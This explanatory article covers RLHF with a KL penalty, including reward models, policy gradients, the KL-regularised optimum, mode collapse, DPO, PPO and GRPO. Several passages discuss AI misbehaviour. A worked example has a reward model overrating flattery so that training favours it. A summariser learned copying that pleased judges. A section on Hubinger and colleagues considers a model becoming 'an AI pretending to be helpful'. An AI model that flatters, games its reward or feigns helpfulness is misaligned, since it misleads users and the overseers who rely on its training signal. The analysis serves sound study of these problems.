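# Reinforcement learning from human feedback with a KL penalty: how it shapes language models and how it differs from natural selection

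## How is a language model trained to give preferred answers?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements about which of its outputs are better. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method's origin to problems that people find hard to specify, such as what makes an answer helpful or a tone right. Developers use RLHF mostly on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large body of documents and to imitate example answers. In its classic form, RLHF includes a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from the version that entered this last stage of training.

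### Tokens, weights and gradient descent

A language model processes text as tokens, the units into which software first cuts the text. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "learning", which may be one token or two, "learn" and "-ing". Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Given any text, a language model outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write an answer, software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

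The probabilities of the single tokens multiply into the probability of a whole answer. For a prompt x and an answer y made of tokens y₁ to yₘ,

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of the United States. If the model gives "Washington" a probability of 0.6, then "DC" 0.5, then the token that ends the answer 0.9, the complete answer has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27. In reinforcement learning, a rule that gives each possible action a probability is called a policy and is written π. A language model is a policy whose actions are answers, so it is written π too.

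Between the text that goes in and the probabilities that come out lies a long calculation containing adjustable numbers, the weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. Training a model means changing its weights, and the standard way to do so is gradient descent. The developers choose a loss, a number that is large when the output is far from what they want. Calculus then gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. These rates together form the gradient, and the program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

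new weights = old weights − α × gradient of the loss

The learning rate α sets the size of the step. For next-token prediction, the usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token. At a probability of 0.20, the loss is 1.61. If a step raises the probability to 0.25, the loss falls to 1.39, and the total probability of the other tokens falls by 0.05 because all the probabilities sum to one.

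### Pretraining and the example answer

Pretraining starts from random weights and applies this loss to an enormous collection of text, more than 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3. The text needs no human labels because the target is the next token in the document. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. Lambert illustrates this with a model that is asked for the capital of France and may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy. In a real example from Lambert, the base version of Llama 3.1 was given the start of a sentence about the US president in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about Florida's governor, online gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built by training Llama 3.1 further, answered in two sentences.

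Zeng and colleagues illustrate this further training with a single prompt, in which a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. In supervised fine-tuning, a person writes a good reply to this prompt (acknowledge the delay, apologise, name a new date), and gradient descent raises the probability of that reply, token by token. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but developers usually apply it only to the answer's tokens so that the model isn't trained to write users' questions. They also wrap each message in special tokens that mark whose turn it is. After enough examples, the model starts answering questions instead of continuing them.

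The best-known use of this stage is InstructGPT, OpenAI's set of models derived from GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned on about 13,000 prompts with example answers, going through the data sixteen times. The model's loss on examples held back from training began to worsen after the first pass, but people's ratings of its answers kept improving. This loss therefore seems to be an imperfect measure of how much people will like a model's answers.

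### From comparisons to a reward model

The fine-tuned model can produce many replies to the student. Suppose the developers sample two. Reply A resembles the polite example, while reply B advises the student to "just say you were busy". A person reads both and picks A.

Asking people to choose between answers is more practical than asking them to score each one. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent numerical ratings, and tests on artificial tasks suggested that comparisons carried almost as much information as ratings. To get more comparisons from each reading, Ouyang and colleagues had people rank four to nine answers to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. They collected these rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

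No person can read every answer that the next stage of training will generate, so the developers train a substitute. A reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer, which outputs one number for a prompt and answer in place of probabilities for the next token. To fit that number to people's choices, developers rely on a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model:

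P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 82%. The loss is again a negative logarithm, this time of the probability assigned to the person's actual choice. It is 0.20 if the person chose A and 1.70 if the person chose B. Gradient descent over many such pairs raises the scores of chosen answers relative to those of rejected ones. Only the difference between scores matters, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would also give 82%. Because the zero point is therefore arbitrary, Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written example answers averaged zero.

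Zeng and colleagues explain the Bradley–Terry formula as a model of how people choose. Each answer has a fixed worth, a person perceives that worth plus some random noise, and the person picks whichever answer looks better at that moment. If the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the choices fit Bradley–Terry exactly. Real choices fit this model only partly. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that people's preferences can run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, which no single scale of scores can represent. Different people also want different things, and a reward model with one score per answer blends their preferences. In the InstructGPT project, any two of the people who labelled the training data agreed on about 73% of comparisons. Reward models trained on their choices predicted those people's preferences 72% of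 the time, and the preferences of colleagues left out of the training data 70% of the time. That is accurate enough to be useful, but the predictions were still wrong for more than a quarter of comparisons.

### The policy-gradient update

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model trains on prompts without supplied answers. For each prompt, the program samples a complete answer (a rollout) from the current policy and scores it with the reward model. It then adjusts the weights to make better-scored rollouts more probable, an update called a policy gradient. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on about 31,000 prompts without any human labels.

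The quantity to increase is the expected reward, the sum over all possible answers of π(y | x) × R(x, y). Nobody can compute that sum, since the number of possible answers is astronomical. An identity from calculus gets round the difficulty: the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of ln π. Substituting it turns the sum into an average over answers drawn from the policy itself:

gradient of expected reward = average over rollouts of [ R(x, y) × gradient of ln π(y | x) ]

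A handful of rollouts is enough for an estimate, and the method needs only the numerical score, regardless of how it was produced.

In a toy example, a policy has one weight, w, and two possible replies, A and B. The probability of A is σ(w), so at w = 0 each reply has probability 0.5, and the gradient of ln π is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. If the reward is 2.0 for A and 0.5 for B, a rollout that produces A changes w by +1.0 times the learning rate. A rollout that produces B changes w by −0.25 times the learning rate, which makes the worse reply slightly more likely because its reward is positive. The average change is +0.375 times the learning rate, which is in the right direction, but individual updates are noisy. Developers reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward, here 1.25. The rewards then become +0.75 for A and −0.75 for B, and either rollout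 changes w by +0.375 times the learning rate. With a learning rate of 1, one update raises the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.59. The baseline doesn't change the average update, and it removes the noise completely in this example but only partly in a real model. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which also limits how far a single batch of rollouts can move the policy.

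### The KL divergence

The reward model has learned from a limited set of texts, and its scores are trustworthy, at best, for texts like those. An optimiser that chases the score alone can leave that territory. Ziegler and colleagues noted that maximising even a simple score for positive sentiment, with no constraint, would lead to incoherent text. The classic recipe therefore keeps a frozen copy of the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, the reference policy, and charges the policy for departing from it. The charge uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

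KL(π ‖ π_ref) = sum over answers y of π(y) × ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

In the example of the two replies, the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and training has moved the policy to 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183, or about 0.19 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping the two distributions gives a different value, 0.22.

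In training, the penalty enters through the reward of each rollout:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Averaged over rollouts, the logarithm equals the KL divergence. The weight β sets how heavily that divergence is penalised. With β = 1, a policy that picks A 80% of the time earns an average score of 1.70 minus a penalty of 0.19, or 1.51. A policy that always picks A scores 2.00 minus a penalty of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), or 1.31. Always picking A therefore gives a lower total, even though A is always the better answer. A smaller β would shift the balance towards A, and the optimal policy has an exact formula. The value of β alone does not determine how large the divergence will be in a given run. Ziegler and colleagues saw runs with the same β end at quite different divergences, and in some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen divergence.

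### A target at every token, or one score for the whole

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the same weights, and their updates are similar. Both follow the gradient of ln π for an answer, but the supervised step uses an answer that somebody else wrote, while the policy-gradient step uses one that the model wrote and multiplies the gradient by the score minus the baseline. One could describe the policy-gradient step as imitation of the model's own text, with a weight that can be negative.

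Supervised training provides much more information per answer, though. An example answer of sixty tokens supplies sixty targets, one at each position, while a rollout of the same length receives a single reward. The update then raises or lowers the probabilities of all sixty tokens together, including those that had no effect on the reward. It takes many rollouts to separate the tokens that matter from those that don't. Supervised training also takes less compute.

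Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) observe in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the supervised loss does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless synonym, since both depart from the example. The loss also trains the model to imitate every example in the data, including poor ones. And the model learns to continue sentences written by people, but in use it must continue its own, including any mistakes. Reinforcement learning scores whole answers that the model itself produces, and it can train the model to avoid an answer. Besides being noisy, however, a policy gradient can learn only from answers the model samples. If the model almost never writes a courteous reply to the professor, no score can reinforce one. RLHF therefore needs a strong starting point, as Lambert stresses, so developers put the supervised stage first.

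### Where the recipe came from

The KL penalty predates its use with human judgements. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network to predict the next note in melodies, kept a fixed copy of it, and used reinforcement learning to improve a second copy while penalising its KL divergence from the first. The rewards came from rules of music theory and, in a second application, from measures of how drug-like a generated molecule was. Listeners found the resulting melodies more pleasing than those of the original network. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, identify this "conservative fine-tuning" as an early form of the objective that RLHF later adopted. Lambert credits the other ingredient of RLHF, a reward learned from people's comparisons, chiefly to 2017 work by Paul Christiano and colleagues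 on agents that played Atari games.

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used human preferences to train GPT-2, a language model with 774 million weights. About 5,000 human choices, each picking the best of four continuations, were enough to teach it a cheerful or a descriptive style, and people preferred the result to the original model's text 86% of the time. Summarisation went less well. After 60,000 choices, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the article, perhaps because copying let the human judges quickly check that a summary was accurate. The judges liked these summaries, but the researchers were less convinced.

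A year later, Stiennon and colleagues repeated the experiment on Reddit posts, with larger models and much closer supervision of the people comparing summaries. People preferred the summaries from their model with 1.3 billion weights to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only supervised training. Part of the advantage came from the models trained on human feedback writing longer summaries, but correcting for length lowered the preference by only about five percentage points.

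In 2022, InstructGPT extended the method from one task to instructions of nearly any kind. People preferred the answers of its smallest version, with 1.3 billion weights, to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, people preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that the training fitted the model to the preferences of about 40 contractors and the researchers who instructed them, rather than to human values in general. When OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year, it said it had used the same training method, with slight differences in how it collected the data.

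A policy gradient makes well-scored behaviour more common, so people often compare it with natural selection. Natural selection occurs when organisms differ in their traits, offspring inherit some of those differences, and the traits affect how many offspring an organism leaves (roughly, its fitness). Traits that aid reproduction then spread through the population. The comparison is interesting largely because selection for reproduction produced people who care about many things besides reproducing, and some writers on AI expect training for reward to produce a similar gap.

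## What does the KL penalty make the model converge to?

Without a penalty, a policy gradient keeps making the best-scored answers more probable as long as training continues. The KL penalty gives training a definite end point, which is a single best probability distribution over answers for each prompt. A short formula gives this distribution in terms of the reference policy, the rewards and β. The formula assumes perfect optimisation, which no real run achieves, but it explains much of what RLHF preserves in a model and what it weakens.

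For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is

J(π) = sum over answers y of π(y) × r(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward, and the second is the price of moving away from the reference policy.

### The penalty, token by token

During training, the program subtracts a KL penalty of β × ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) from the reward of each rollout. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm is a sum with one term per token. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each token usually receives its own share of the penalty, while the reward model's score comes only at the end of the answer.

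In the earlier example, the policy gives the two words of "Washington DC" and the token that ends the answer probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9. If the reference policy gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the log-ratios are 0.182, 0.223 and 0. They add up to 0.405, which is ln(0.27/0.18), the log-ratio for the whole answer. With β = 0.1, the penalty subtracts about 0.04 from the answer's reward. A token that is less probable under the policy than under the reference policy raises the reward slightly, but the penalty averaged over the policy's own answers is never negative.

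The penalty also splits into two parts, as a short lemma in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = entropy of π + average of ln π_ref(y) over answers drawn from π

Entropy, −sum of π(y) × ln π(y), measures how widely a policy spreads its probability across answers. The part of the penalty that contains entropy therefore favours variety, while the other part favours answers that were already probable.

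### Deriving the optimum

To find the best policy, write J as a single sum, take out a factor of −β, and use the fact that r(y)/β is the logarithm of e^(r(y)/β):

J(π) = −β × sum over y of π(y) × ln( π(y) / (π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β)) )

This is almost a KL divergence. The only obstacle is that the weights π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) do not add up to one, as probabilities must. Call their sum Z and divide by it:

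π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

With this substitution, the objective becomes

J(π) = β × ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on the policy, so J is largest when the remaining KL divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*. Under π*, the probability of each answer is its reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

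In the earlier example, reply A has a reward of 2.0 and the other reply has a reward of 0.5. With equal reference probabilities and β = 1, the formula gives A a probability of 0.82, which is also the predicted chance that a person prefers A. The two numbers match because of these settings, and would differ if only β were changed.

At the optimum, every answer's reward minus its penalty equals the same value, β × ln Z. A high-scoring answer's probability has risen far enough above its reference probability that the penalty cancels its advantage. Subtracting the average therefore leaves zero for every answer, and the average policy gradient update is zero.

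### A worked example with an overrated answer

Suppose the student who wrote to the professor could receive only three replies. A curt reply has a reference probability of 0.70 and a reward of 0. A courteous reply has a probability of 0.29 and a reward of 1. A page of flattery has a probability of only 0.01, but the reward model overrates it with a reward of 3.

At β = 1, the factors e^(r/β) are 1, 2.72 and 20.1. Multiplying these by the reference probabilities gives weights of 0.70, 0.79 and 0.20, which add up to 1.69. Dividing each weight by that sum gives the second row of the table, and the same steps give the rows below it.

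| Policy | Curt | Courteous | Flattering | Expected reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.3 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 2.07 | 2.2 |
| Optimum at β = 0.25 | under 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.98 | 4.5 |

At β = 1, the courteous reply is the most likely, and the penalty mostly limits the effect of the reward model's mistake. At β = 0.5, the model gives the flattering reply more than half the time. Each halving of β squares every factor, so the factor for flattery grows from 20 to about 400 at β = 0.5 and about 160,000 at β = 0.25. A reference probability of one in a hundred does little to offset factors that large. The replicator equation, a standard model of natural selection, multiplies the shares of a population by exponential factors of the same form.

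If a policy always gives the same answer, its divergence from the reference model is the negative logarithm of that answer's reference probability. The flattering answer has a reference probability of 0.01, so a policy that always gave it would have a divergence of −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats. For an answer with one chance in a million, the divergence is only 13.8 nats, which at β = 0.1 is a penalty of 1.4 units of reward. The penalty therefore slows the move towards rare answers but doesn't forbid it, and the damage depends on how badly the reward model misjudges those answers.

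### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues first consider the case where β is zero. Expected reward is an average, so any probability on an answer below the best one lowers it. The optimum therefore puts all the probability on the single best-scored answer, or on several if they tie exactly. They call this distribution collapse. It would occur even if training avoided two better-known problems of reinforcement learning by trying every possible answer and using a reward that matched human preferences perfectly. They cite less fluent and more repetitive text as signs of collapse in work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code.

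Whether collapse onto a truly best answer is bad depends on what the model is for. A person who asks for a translation may want only the best one. Korbak and colleagues grant that there is a case for this view, but reply that a full distribution also carries information about the model's uncertainty, which is useful when errors have serious consequences. The most probable output is also often poor, and methods that draw several answers and compare them do better. Someone who wants the model to make decisions could still argue that the reward should account for variety where it matters. On that view, closeness to the reference policy is a rough substitute for a goal nobody has yet specified properly.

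The penalty turns training into a problem of Bayesian inference. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, multiplies the probability of each hypothesis before the evidence (the prior) by how well the hypothesis fits the evidence, then rescales the results to add up to one. The formula for π* has exactly this form. The reference policy is the prior, e^(r/β) is the fit to the evidence, and π* is the revised distribution, or posterior.

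We could produce the distribution in the table's second row by drawing replies from the reference policy, keeping each with probability e^(r − 3), and redrawing whenever we discard one. This keeps 5% of curt replies, 14% of courteous ones and all flattering ones, so the three types appear among the kept replies in the proportions 0.41, 0.47 and 0.12. Korbak and colleagues point out that filtering a model's output this way approximates a posterior when the model is used, while training with a KL penalty approximates it in advance. The weight β sets how much the reward counts as evidence. At β = 0.02, every reward counts fifty times as heavily as at β = 1.

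Korbak and colleagues see a practical benefit in separating the choice of a target distribution from the method used to reach it. A bad result can then be traced to a badly chosen target or to a poor approximation of a good one. They also suggest that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. They argue that reinforcement learning degrades the model without a divergence penalty, while other methods that minimise a divergence work well without being reinforcement learning, so the divergence must account for the success.

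The algebra is correct, but that last step is weaker. It shows that the penalty is necessary, and gives little reason to think the reward is evidence for anything. In ordinary Bayesian reasoning the evidence comes from the world, whereas here the developers supply it. If the reward model gives flattery too much reward, the correct posterior will favour flattery. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model is always a proxy and that a policy can exploit its errors, and they call their proposal preliminary. The proposal does not explain why expected reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in experiments at Anthropic, and it gives developers little help in choosing settings such as β.

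### Helpful, or pretending to be helpful

If training is a Bayesian update, the evidence may not distinguish between some hypotheses. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, in *Interactions with other approaches*, consider a pretrained model as a predictor of text that RLHF conditions on some fact. A reward for showing a cat in a camera image corresponds to a clear fact, that a cat is in the frame. It is less clear what fact a reward for helpfulness corresponds to. The model could end up predicting the words of "a very helpful AI" or of "an AI pretending to be helpful", since both would score well.

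Suppose the reference policy behaves like a mixture of the two characters, with a weight of 0.6 on the helpful one and 0.4 on the pretender, and both would write the same replies to every training prompt. By Bayes' rule, the evidence then multiplies both weights by the same factor, so the odds stay at 3 to 2 for any β, and more training of the same kind cannot change them. Only prompts that the pretender would answer differently, with replies that the reward would score differently, could separate the two. The outcome therefore depends on how probable the model's earlier training made each character.

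The example assumes that a language model is a mixture of possible authors. Hubinger and colleagues present this only as a hypothesis about what RLHF produces, and they consider it hard to verify. But the ambiguity remains even without this assumption, because the objective scores only the answers to the training prompts. Two policies that behave identically on those prompts have the same reward and the same penalty, even if they behave differently on other prompts.

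Hubinger and colleagues propose ways to make the update easier to interpret. Developers could ask people how likely an answer is to have some property and use the logarithm of that probability as the reward. At β = 1, e^r is then the probability, so the optimum is the reference policy conditioned on the property. Failing that, a bounded reward limits the size of the update. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the odds between two answers can change by at most a factor of e^(1/β).

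### What the optimum preserves

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z and leaves a rule about odds:

π*(a) / π*(b) = ( π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) ) × e^((r(a) − r(b))/β)

At the optimum, an answer with a reference probability of zero stays at zero, because any other value would make the penalty infinite. Every other answer keeps some probability, though it may be tiny. Adding the same amount to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change the optimum, which is convenient because the reward model's zero point is arbitrary. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this last property also holds for a family of other penalties, although their optima replace the exponential with other functions.

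Two answers with equal rewards keep the relative probability they had under the reference policy, regardless of β. If one correct proof is fifteen times as probable as another before training, it is still fifteen times as probable at the optimum, although both have gained probability from wrong proofs.

The higher-scoring of two answers need not end up more probable, either. In the worked example, the flattering reply scores 3 points more than the curt one, but at β = 1 the curt reply is still more than three times as probable. The flattering reply becomes more probable only when β falls below 0.71, which is the reward gap of 3 divided by the natural logarithm of 70, the initial odds in favor of the curt reply. The penalty would also limit the probability of an excellent answer that was rare in the initial model.

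### How diversity is lost all the same

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, because every answer with nonzero probability under the reference model keeps a nonzero probability. This is mathematically correct, but the guarantee is very weak. In the worked example, the curt and courteous replies have a combined probability of only 1% at β = 0.25.

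GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the odds rule to argue that the optimum usually lacks variety. If the reference policy makes two answers equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, then with β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, the better answer becomes more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. A reward model will nearly always score two good essays further apart than its accuracy justifies, and at such a β even a small difference puts nearly all the probability on the higher-scoring one. Exactly equal rewards, as when an automatic check gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, avoid this problem but preserve any imbalance in the reference policy. A rare correct method remains rare next to a common one, and lowering β does not change their ratio.

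These findings revise a point in Hubinger and colleagues' account, which treats the narrowness of RLHF models as a departure from the Bayesian ideal and traces it to the direction of a KL divergence between the model and human writing. If human approval measures how likely a person would be to write a text, RLHF penalises a model for writing what people would not, but hardly for leaving out what they would. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that a sufficiently flexible policy can reach a varied or a narrow optimum with either direction, depending on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities. The worked example supports this. At β = 1, swapping the two distributions in the penalty gives KL(π_ref ‖ π), supposedly the more inclusive version, but its optimum is roughly 0.23, 0.14 and 0.62, with five times as much flattery as the usual one.

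However, lowering the penalty can increase variety before reducing it. In the three-reply example, entropy is 0.65 under the reference policy, rises to 0.97 at β = 1, where the curt reply no longer dominates, and falls to 0.06 at β = 0.25.

Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026) address the same weakness in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*. They prove that, of all the policies that reach a given expected reward, the RLHF optimum is the closest to the reference policy. Because this doesn't require the policy to cover all the good answers, they instead look for the policy with the highest entropy at the given reward. Its formula is e^(λr)/Z, where λ sets the required quality, and it doesn't include the reference policy. A second version also limits the KL divergence, and its formula includes the reference probabilities raised to an exponent between 0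 and 1. An exponent of 0.5 turns 0.9 into 0.95 and 0.3 into 0.55, so the rarer answer becomes relatively more likely.

Pan and colleagues trained four models with 1 to 8 billion weights and tested them on a set of open-ended questions. Both versions produced more varied answers than RLHF with every model, and GPT-4o's grades showed no general loss of quality. Dropping the reference policy has a drawback in principle, however. Sensible strings of tokens are a tiny minority of all possible strings, and without a reference policy only the reward separates them from the rest. Pan and colleagues accordingly say that the benefit depends on how good the reference policy is.

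GX-Chen and colleagues keep the reference policy and adjust the rewards. Their method selects the answers above a quality threshold and uses the one with the highest reference probability as an anchor. Every other answer y above the threshold gets the anchor's reward plus a bonus of β × ln(π_ref(anchor)/π_ref(y)). The bonus exactly offsets the answer's lower reference probability, so all answers above the threshold are equally probable at the new optimum. In a test on creative questions, a model with 1.7 billion weights trained this way got higher scores than conventionally trained models from a reward model not used in its training, and it also did better on most measures of diversity.

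### Direct preference optimisation

The formula for the optimum also gives developers a way to skip reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solve it for the reward:

r(y) = β × ln( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β × ln Z

Any policy is therefore the optimum for some reward, and one can read that reward off from how far the policy has moved each answer. The obstacle is Z, a sum over all possible answers. But the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z is the same in both, so it cancels:

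P(A preferred to B) = σ( β × ln(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − β × ln(π(B)/π_ref(B)) )

The policy now takes the place of the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy by gradient descent on the negative logarithm of this probability, using pairs of answers that people have already compared, so it needs no rollouts. At the β = 1 optimum of the worked example, the courteous reply has a log-ratio of 0.48 and the curt one −0.52. The difference of 1.0 equals the gap between their rewards.

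Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion weights. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries of Reddit posts above human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for summaries from PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm. People who compared the two directly preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time.

DPO and RLHF can produce different policies even though they share a formula. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines pairs in which the reference policy strongly favours the answer that people rejected. The RLHF optimum can then still make the lower-scored answer more probable, as with curtness and flattery above. DPO can do the same while its loss steadily falls, because the loss measures improvement over the reference policy, not which answer is more probable. Its gradient also weakens as the policy improves, so training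 may stall before the preferred answer becomes the more probable one. With unlimited comparisons that follow Bradley–Terry exactly, however, the DPO loss is lowest at the same odds as the RLHF optimum, whichever answer those odds favour, so the paper goes too far in concluding that the two methods pursue different objectives in such cases. The methods do diverge when the set of comparisons is limited and many of them are judged only once.

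### How close a real run comes

In the formula, the probability of every answer can be adjusted separately. A real policy produces all its probabilities from one set of weights, and Korbak and colleagues note that the network may not be able to represent the target. Training also uses only a sample of answers and stops after a limited number of steps.

Ziegler and colleagues measured the gap between the trained policy and the optimal one in a setting where they knew the reward exactly, a computed score for positive sentiment. They estimated the reward that the optimal policy would earn at a given KL divergence by drawing many continuations from the reference policy and weighting each by e^(r/β). After 2 million rollouts, the number in their main experiments, the trained policy earned much less than this estimate. Much longer training closed most of the gap. They could not make the comparison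 at larger divergences, because the continuations that the optimal policy is most likely to produce are too rare in samples from the reference policy.

The policy a model reaches also depends on the algorithm. Rafailov and colleagues compared the reward that different methods earned at each KL divergence on a similar sentiment task, using 22 training runs. DPO and PPO have the same optimum in theory, but DPO earned more reward at every divergence, even when PPO used the true reward instead of a learned one, so at least one of the two must have been far from the best attainable policy.

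Training can also leave a model with less variety than the optimum has. GX-Chen and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter model to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded either number equally, provided the format was right. At the optimum, the two numbers would keep their original odds. But across several values of β, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number, most often 1, which was more likely at the start. With the adjusted rewards, many runs produced both numbers about equally often.

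*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising expected reward. The KL penalty only counteracts this pressure, and developers have to tune it carefully. A small example shows one way the pressure can arise. Suppose a policy has one adjustable number per answer, as in the simplest models of such training, and gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 and a wrong answer 0.2. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0, the average reward is 0.8, and both correct answers beat it by 0.2. But the policy-gradient update also scales with an answer's own probability, so one step with a learning rate of 1 raises the first answer's number by 0.12 and the second's by only 0.04. The odds between these two equally good answers move from 3.0 to about 3.25. The penalty would eventually pull the odds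 back, but the pull is weak when β is small, and once an answer stops appearing among the rollouts, the policy gradient has no samples of it to reinforce.

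## Do developers still use KL penalties and short rollouts?

The classic recipe of a reward model, a fixed reference policy and fairly short answers describes InstructGPT well but only partly fits the models of 2025 and 2026. Developers now do much of their reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, using problems that a program can check, such as maths questions with known answers or code with tests. Some developers keep a weak KL penalty in this training, and others have removed it. The longest rollouts have grown from about a thousand tokens to tens of thousands.

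Nearly all the public evidence comes from developers who release their models' weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not normally publish the KL weight, clipping range or rollout lengths they use to train their leading models, or say whether they use a reference policy, so outsiders cannot tell how closely that training resembles the published recipes.

### How PPO limits each update

Sampling rollouts is slow, so developers like to make several updates from one batch. After the first update, however, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the rollouts. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, noted that repeated updates on the same data often change a policy destructively. Their method, PPO, compares the policy with the version that produced the batch:

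ρ = π(token) / π_old(token)

objective for the token = min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

The advantage A measures how much better the result was than expected. In PPO, a second network, the value model, estimates the expected result. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the permitted range with the nearest end of that range.

Suppose the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.50, the advantage is +1 and ε is 0.2. The objective rises with the token's probability until that probability reaches 0.60, where the ratio of new to old probability is 1.2. Above 0.60 the objective is flat, so this token no longer contributes to the weight update. With an advantage of −1, the token stops contributing once its probability falls below 0.40.

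The minimum in the formula matters when an update has moved a token's probability the wrong way. If the advantage is −1 but the probability has risen to 0.70, the two candidates are −1.4 and −1.2. The minimum is −1.4, which still has a gradient, so training can undo the mistake. Clipping only removes the token's own gradient for going further, so updates driven by other tokens can still move its probability past the limit.

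Schulman and colleagues compared several versions on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74. Training with neither averaged −0.39 because it scored very low on one task.

### How GRPO scores answers against each other

The value model is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and compute. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without it. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers and uses the group's average reward as the baseline:

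A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, and the clipped objective then works as in PPO.

If the policy writes 16 answers to a maths problem, earning 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one, and four are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes nothing to the policy gradient. Developers therefore choose problems that the model solves only some of the time.

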